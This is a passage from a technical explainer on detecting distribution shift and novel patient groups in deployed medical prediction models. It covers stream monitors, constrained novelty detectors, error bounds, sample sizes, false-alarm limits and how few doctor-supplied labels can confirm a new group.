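| Quiet | Alarm | Outcomes changed for similar patients | Looks like a known disease | A new treatment |

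In tests on three datasets with changed outcomes, the outcome monitor took 116 to 190 records on average to raise an alarm. A method that tracked prediction errors directly, with the same 1% limit on false alarms, took 537 to 803. An unweighted martingale was about as fast as WATCH, but it also raised an alarm after a mild, harmless shift in medical-spending data. WATCH adapted to that shift and raised no alarm.

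Adapting can also hide a new group, because WATCH learns its weights from incoming records that may include novel ones. As with other weighted p-values, a novel patient's own weight can then outweigh the evidence that the patient is novel. In Prinster and colleagues' tests, WATCH still raised alarms under extreme shifts, so the weights didn't hide every shift.

The 1% limit requires that each record not depend on the order of earlier ones, given their values. Prinster and colleagues added this condition when they corrected their theorem in the fifth version of the paper. The limit also assumes correct weights and independent p-values. To save computation, WATCH stops adding records to its calibration set once it begins adapting. The later p-values then share one fixed sample and aren't fully independent, so the limit is only approximate.

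A hospital that can tolerate occasional false alarms can use the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which adds up the martingale's growth since every possible starting time. It guarantees only that the average wait for a false alarm is at least $c$ records. With $c=20{,}000$ and 1,000 patients a week, the average wait is at least 20 weeks. In the same tests, the procedure shortened WATCH's detection delay to between 102 and 156 records.

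### From an alarm to a search

A hospital could connect a stream monitor to a novelty detector as follows:

1. Monitor the inputs continuously, and the outcomes as they arrive.
2. After an alarm, estimate when the change began. On a CUSUM chart, the starting point $s$ that gives the largest sum is a natural estimate.
3. Run the constrained detector on records from after that date, with the original source data for comparison.
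4. Ask doctors to examine some of the flagged patients. If they belong to known groups, add their records to the source and restart the monitor.

Estimating when the change happened can make the novel group easier to find. Suppose the group appeared 2,000 records ago and has made up 5% of patients since then. Its 100 members make up only 1% of the last 10,000 records but 5% of the last 2,000.

The alarm may come before the detector has enough records to find a new group. In the running example, a two-sample test could fire after 30 target records, with only one or two novel patients among them. The hospital should then keep collecting records and repeat the search. It should also run the detector on a schedule, even without an alarm, because a new group can leave accuracy unchanged or be too small for a population-wide test to detect.

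If the hospital wants a guaranteed limit on the false discovery rate among flagged patients, it should test records that arrive after the alarm. The records that triggered the alarm are more likely than usual to look strange by chance, and their p-values don't account for this.

*A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes how Clalit Health Services used the monitoring step on a model that predicts which chronic patients will need hospital care, so that nurses can contact them first. In mid-2023, the input monitor detected a shift in patients' latest results for lactate dehydrogenase, a blood test. Researchers then ran the model on data from June 2023 to September 2024, with and without a correction to those values. They concluded that the drift could have affected the predictions if the model had relied more heavily on that test.

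Many medical tools lack even this step. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a finding that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration have a plan for surveillance after deployment.

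## How small a group can be found, and what must be set by judgement

After an alarm, a hospital must decide how many records to collect before searching for a new group, and how many false alarms to accept from the search. The error bound that Wald and Saria proved for the constrained rule provides a cautious estimate of how many records are needed, but the user must still decide mostly by judgement how many false alarms to accept.

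### Sample sizes from the error bound

With $\delta = 0.01$ and 10,000 records in each dataset, the bound's sampling term, $\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}\,(1/\sqrt{n_S}+1/\sqrt{n_T})$, is about 0.061. In the running example, flagging nothing gives an error of 0.05, which is already below this term alone, so the theorem guarantees nothing useful for a 5% group. Reducing the term to 0.01 takes about 370,000 records in each dataset.

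Two other terms also depend on the sample size. The theorem requires a false-alarm limit of at least $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2n_S}$ even for a perfect detector, which is about 1.5% with 10,000 source records, and the bound adds twice that limit. It also adds $4\varepsilon_{\text{shift}}$, and in the running example $\varepsilon_{\text{shift}}$ has to be about five times the limit. The table gives the bound for a perfect detector at the lowest permitted limit, leaving out model complexity:

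| Records in each dataset | Lowest permitted limit | Sampling term | Bound without background shift | Bound with the running example's shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 6.1% | 9.1% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 0.48% | 1.9% | 2.9% | 12% |
| 370,000 | 0.25% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 6.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.15% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 3.9% |

The guarantee is better than flagging nothing only if the bound is smaller than the novel share. Without background shift, this takes about 33,000 records in each dataset for a 5% group, 830,000 for a 1% group and 21 million for a 0.2% group. With the running example's shift, a 5% group takes about 620,000 records in each dataset.

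Model complexity makes these numbers much worse. The linear detector in the intensive-care tests used 714 measurements, and a standard upper bound on its Rademacher complexity is about 0.36 for each dataset of 10,000 records. By the same formula, each dataset would need about 190 million records for the two complexity terms to add up to 0.01.

These figures are conservative, so detection may need less data. The inequality behind the sampling term covers every possible flag rate, including rates near 50%, where chance variation is largest. It allows for an error of 1.5 percentage points in a source false-alarm rate measured on 10,000 records, but if the true rate is 1%, the measured rate typically varies by only 0.1 points. The complexity terms are also conservative, because they allow for the worst detector in the family and for data that make its errors as large as possible. When a perfect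 detector exists, the faster rate that Mansouri and Ben-David proved can also apply.

### What the experiments found about group size

The runs on mouse cells had novel groups of very different sizes. Wald and Saria list the share and the scores for each run, sorted here by share:

| Novel share | AUPRC of the domain classifier | AUPRC of CoNoC |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1% | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| 1.8% | 0.27 | 0.51 |
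| 3.9% | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 4.6% | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| 5.2% | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 6.7% | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| 15.3% | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| 23.7% | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The smallest group was easier to find than several larger ones. For groups with shares between 1% and 7%, size probably mattered less than how distinctive the group was and how the known cells had shifted. All the methods performed poorly on groups with shares below about 0.2%. Wald and Saria left such groups out of their experiments, so the published averages do not include the groups that were hardest to find.

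The 0.2% figure isn't a general limit, because the same share gives a detector far more to learn from in a larger target. A share of 0.2% means 20 records in a target of 10,000 but 2,000 in a target of a million. Chaudhari and colleagues report failures at a higher threshold than 0.2%, with every method they compared with CoLOR failing when the novel share was below 1%.

CoLOR lost its advantage when the novel group was large. On the SUN397 photographs, it was clearly ahead when the novel share was below 0.2, but the other methods caught up quickly above 0.3. Wald and Saria saw a similar narrowing in the cell data. Their explanation is that a large novel group accounts for most of the difference between source and target, so a domain classifier learns to separate it. In the running example, the novel group would overtake B as the largest source of surplus records once its share reached about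 29%.

A large group is also easy to find by hand. Chaudhari and colleagues did not search for groups that made up more than 45% of the target because looking at randomly chosen records would reveal them.

The list of minimum flag rates also matters for small groups. The lowest rate on CoLOR's list was 2%. If 0.5% of a target of 10,000 records is novel, it contains 50 novel records, but a detector that meets a 2% minimum must flag at least 200, so at least 150 of its flags are wrong.

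### How many flags a doctor has to read

With a false-alarm limit of 1%, the rule flags 832 records in the running example, 500 of them correctly. Reading them all at ten minutes each would take about 139 hours, including 55 spent on patients from known groups.

The number of false alarms hardly depends on the size of the novel group, so a smaller group makes each flag less informative. The next table keeps the same shift and the same limit, with 10,000 target records. Its last two columns show how many records a doctor has to read for a 95% chance of seeing at least one novel case:

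| Novel share | Novel records flagged | Known records flagged | Share of flags that are right | Flagged records to read | Random target records to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 332 | 60% | 4 | 59 |
| 1% | 100 | 346 | 22% | 12 | 294 |
| 0.2% | 20 | 349 | 5% | 50 | 1,390 |

These figures assume that the detector ranks every novel record first, which real detectors don't do. But they show that a detector can save a lot of work even when most of its alarms are false. For a 0.2% group, it cuts the number of records to read from 1,390 to 50.

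Even with no novel group, the rule would flag 350 records. A hospital therefore can't treat the flags as evidence of a new disease until someone has read some of the flagged records. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would reduce the false alarms to about 35, and with a 0.2% novel group, 36% of the flags would be correct. But that limit allows only ten false alarms in 10,000 source records, so chance has a large effect on which detectors pass.

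### Choosing the false-alarm limit

The limit $\beta$ should be close to the source false-alarm rate of the best available detector, $\beta(h^*)$. Wald and Saria suggest setting it to zero, plus an allowance for sampling error, when the group has a distinctive visual pattern. For vital signs and laboratory results, where new patients may resemble some earlier ones, they suggest that regulators and medical experts decide how much overlap deserves investigation.

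Suppose that 300 of the 500 novel patients look unlike anyone in the source. The other 200 look like a familiar kind of patient that makes up 0.5% of both the source and the known target cases. The best detector flags everyone who looks like this, since that catches 200 novel patients at the cost of about 48 known ones. The limit then has the following effect:

| Limit $\beta$ | Novel records flagged | Known records flagged | Error |
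|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 0 | 2.0% |
| 0.1% | 340 | 10 | 1.7% |
| 0.5% | 500 | 48 | 0.5% |
| 1% | 500 | 214 | 2.1% |
| 5% | 500 | 1,544 | 15.4% |

A limit below 0.5% misses some of the overlapping patients, but raising it above 0.5% catches no more of them, and the rest of the allowance goes to group B.

Raising the limit doesn't always recover an overlapping group. If the familiar patients made up 2% of the source instead of 0.5%, flagging them would add 1.95 points of target flags for each point of source false alarms, compared with 3.3 points for flagging B. The rule would therefore have to flag all of B before it reached the 200 novel patients.

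Wald and Saria used a limit of 0.01 in their experiments, as did Chaudhari and colleagues. To test this choice on the cell data, Wald and Saria kept the trained models and changed only the limit used to select among them. Lower limits gave better results, and as the limit rose, the scores became noisier and fell to about the same level as the domain classifier's. This fits the oracle's AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99 on these data, which suggests that the best detector needs to raise very few false alarms. On the intensive-care records, where the oracle was less accurate, lowering the limit did not help.

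Chaudhari and colleagues varied the limit from 1% to 5% on SUN397, and CoLOR's AUPRC stayed at roughly 0.9 or above for all three novel groups. That is reassuring for distinctive groups with good pretrained features, but the test did not include limits below 1%, where the cell data showed an improvement.

The 0.01 default has little theoretical support. Chaudhari and colleagues describe it as well within the bounds they calculated from the earlier theorem, but that theorem sets a minimum for the limit. At $\delta = 0.01$, a 1% limit needs at least 23,000 source records, even if the detector is perfect and has no complexity. The known classes in the CIFAR100 tests had only 10,000 training images to divide between source and target. The default is a rule of thumb that worked on several datasets, and Chaudhari and colleagues leave better ways of choosing the limit to future research.

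### Measuring the shift at a second hospital

The monitoring data can't reveal the rare-event divergence $d_\beta$, so Wald and Saria propose measuring it between the source and a second hospital with no new disease. Engineers train a detector $h$ to flag as large a fraction $Q(h)$ of that hospital's records as possible within the limit, and the estimate is

$$\hat d_\beta = 2\max_{h:\,\beta(h)\le\beta}\bigl[Q(h)-\beta(h)\bigr].$$

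Suppose the second hospital's records are 30% A and 70% B, like the known target cases in the running example. The best detector at a 1% limit then flags 1% of the source records and 3.5% of the second hospital's. The estimate is $2\times(0.035-0.01)=0.05$, which is the true divergence.

The hospital can use this number to limit how many of its flags could be known cases. A detector that flags 1% of the source can flag at most $1\% + 2.5\% = 3.5\%$ of known target cases, or 350 of 10,000 records. The constrained rule flagged 832, so at least 482 are novel.

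This conclusion can be wrong if the shift is smaller at the second hospital than in the target. If B made up only 40% of the second hospital's patients, the estimate would be 0.02. The hospital would then expect at most 200 false alarms and conclude that at least 632 flagged patients were novel, when only 500 exist. If the target had no novel group, the same reasoning would lead to the false conclusion that at least 150 of the rule's 350 false alarms were novel patients.

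The opposite error arises if the new disease has already reached the second hospital. If it makes up 5% of patients there too, the estimated divergence rises to about 0.15. By this calculation, all 832 flagged patients could then come from the known population, so the evidence for a new group disappears. In a pandemic, a hospital that is still free of the disease may also have had little change in its patient mix, which would make it a poor guide to the shift elsewhere.

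The estimate can also be too low because training failed to find the event that grew most. Testing the detector on held-out records removes the effect of memorization, but it doesn't show whether training missed a better detector. The formula covers only events that are more common at the second hospital, although the definition of $d_\beta$ also includes events that became rarer. Wald and Saria's proof handles the rarer events by reversing the detector's decisions, but a reversed detector would flag nearly all of the source and exceed the limit. This gap matters little in practice, since a rare event that disappears adds at most $2\beta$ to the divergence.

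The oracle test for separability can't be run in deployment. Chaudhari and colleagues instead recommend treating a known class as unknown, adding it to the target in different proportions, and seeing at what proportion the detector stops finding it. For example, a hospital could remove all pneumonia patients from the source data, then check whether the detector finds pneumonia patients when they make up 5%, 1% and 0.2% of the second hospital's records. This would test detection under a real difference between populations, though a new disease may be less distinctive than pneumonia.

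### What a few labels can settle

Target labels can settle questions that unlabelled data leave open, as in the two problems with identical data. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for the related task of building prediction sets. A prediction set is a list of plausible labels for one case, such as several possible diagnoses for a patient. For each disease, the list should include the correct diagnosis for at least, say, 90% of patients, without being needlessly long.

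Each disease needs its own threshold, which depends on the scores of target patients who have it. Two hospitals can have identical source data and unlabelled target data but need different thresholds, because the same kind of patient has the disease in one hospital but not in the other. A method without target labels can't tell the hospitals apart, so if it is reliable in both, it must return unnecessarily long lists in one. Han and colleagues note that a suitable assumption about the shift removes this obstacle.

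They also calculate how many labels would remove the obstacle. For $K$ classes and a tolerance $\varepsilon$ in each threshold, the total is of order

$$\frac{K\ln K}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

With 60 classes, a 90% target for each and 95% confidence in all of them together, the method needs 74 labels per class, or 4,440 in total, before it can set any finite threshold. With fewer, it meets the target by putting the class on every list. Using a small number of target labels can also be worse than using none. In a test on recognizing 60 human actions in new people, thresholds set from 19 target labels per class covered the hardest classes less well than thresholds set from the source data. Thresholds from target labels became better at about 42 labels per class.

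A simple version of Han and colleagues' method applies to novelty detection, although they don't study it. Suppose doctors identify 29 randomly chosen members of the novel group, and the hospital sets the detector's threshold at the lowest of their scores. The chance that this threshold misses more than 10% of the group is at most $0.9^{29}$, or about 4.7%. The 29 patients must come from the whole group, because a sample of flagged patients would leave out those with low scores. Finding them by testing random target patients takes about 580 tests on average if the group makes up 5% of target patients, and 2,900 if it makes up 1%.

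Checking an existing detector takes fewer labels. In the running example, doctors could read 100 of the 832 flagged records, chosen at random. They would find about 60 novel patients, which implies roughly 425 to 575 novel patients in the whole flagged set. If they also read 300 random unflagged records and found no novel cases, the hospital could be 95% confident that the detector had missed fewer than about 90. With these 400 labels, the hospital would know that a new group exists, roughly how large it is, and that the detector has probably found at least four-fifths of it. This requires no assumption about how the known population has shifted, but doctors must be able to recognize a novel case when they see one.

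Labels can also replace some of the judgement in choosing $\beta$. In the example with overlapping patients, raising $\beta$ from 0.1% to 0.5% adds 198 flags, of which 81% are right. Raising it from 0.5% to 1% adds 166 flags, all wrong. Reading ten of the newly flagged records at each step would probably show where to stop.

Labelling records is a less efficient way to find missed cases when the group is very small. If the novel share is 0.2%, the target contains only 20 novel records. Reading 300 unflagged records without finding one would still be consistent with more than 90 missed cases, over four times the size of the group. To be 95% confident that the detector had missed no more than about ten, doctors would have to read about 2,500 unflagged records.
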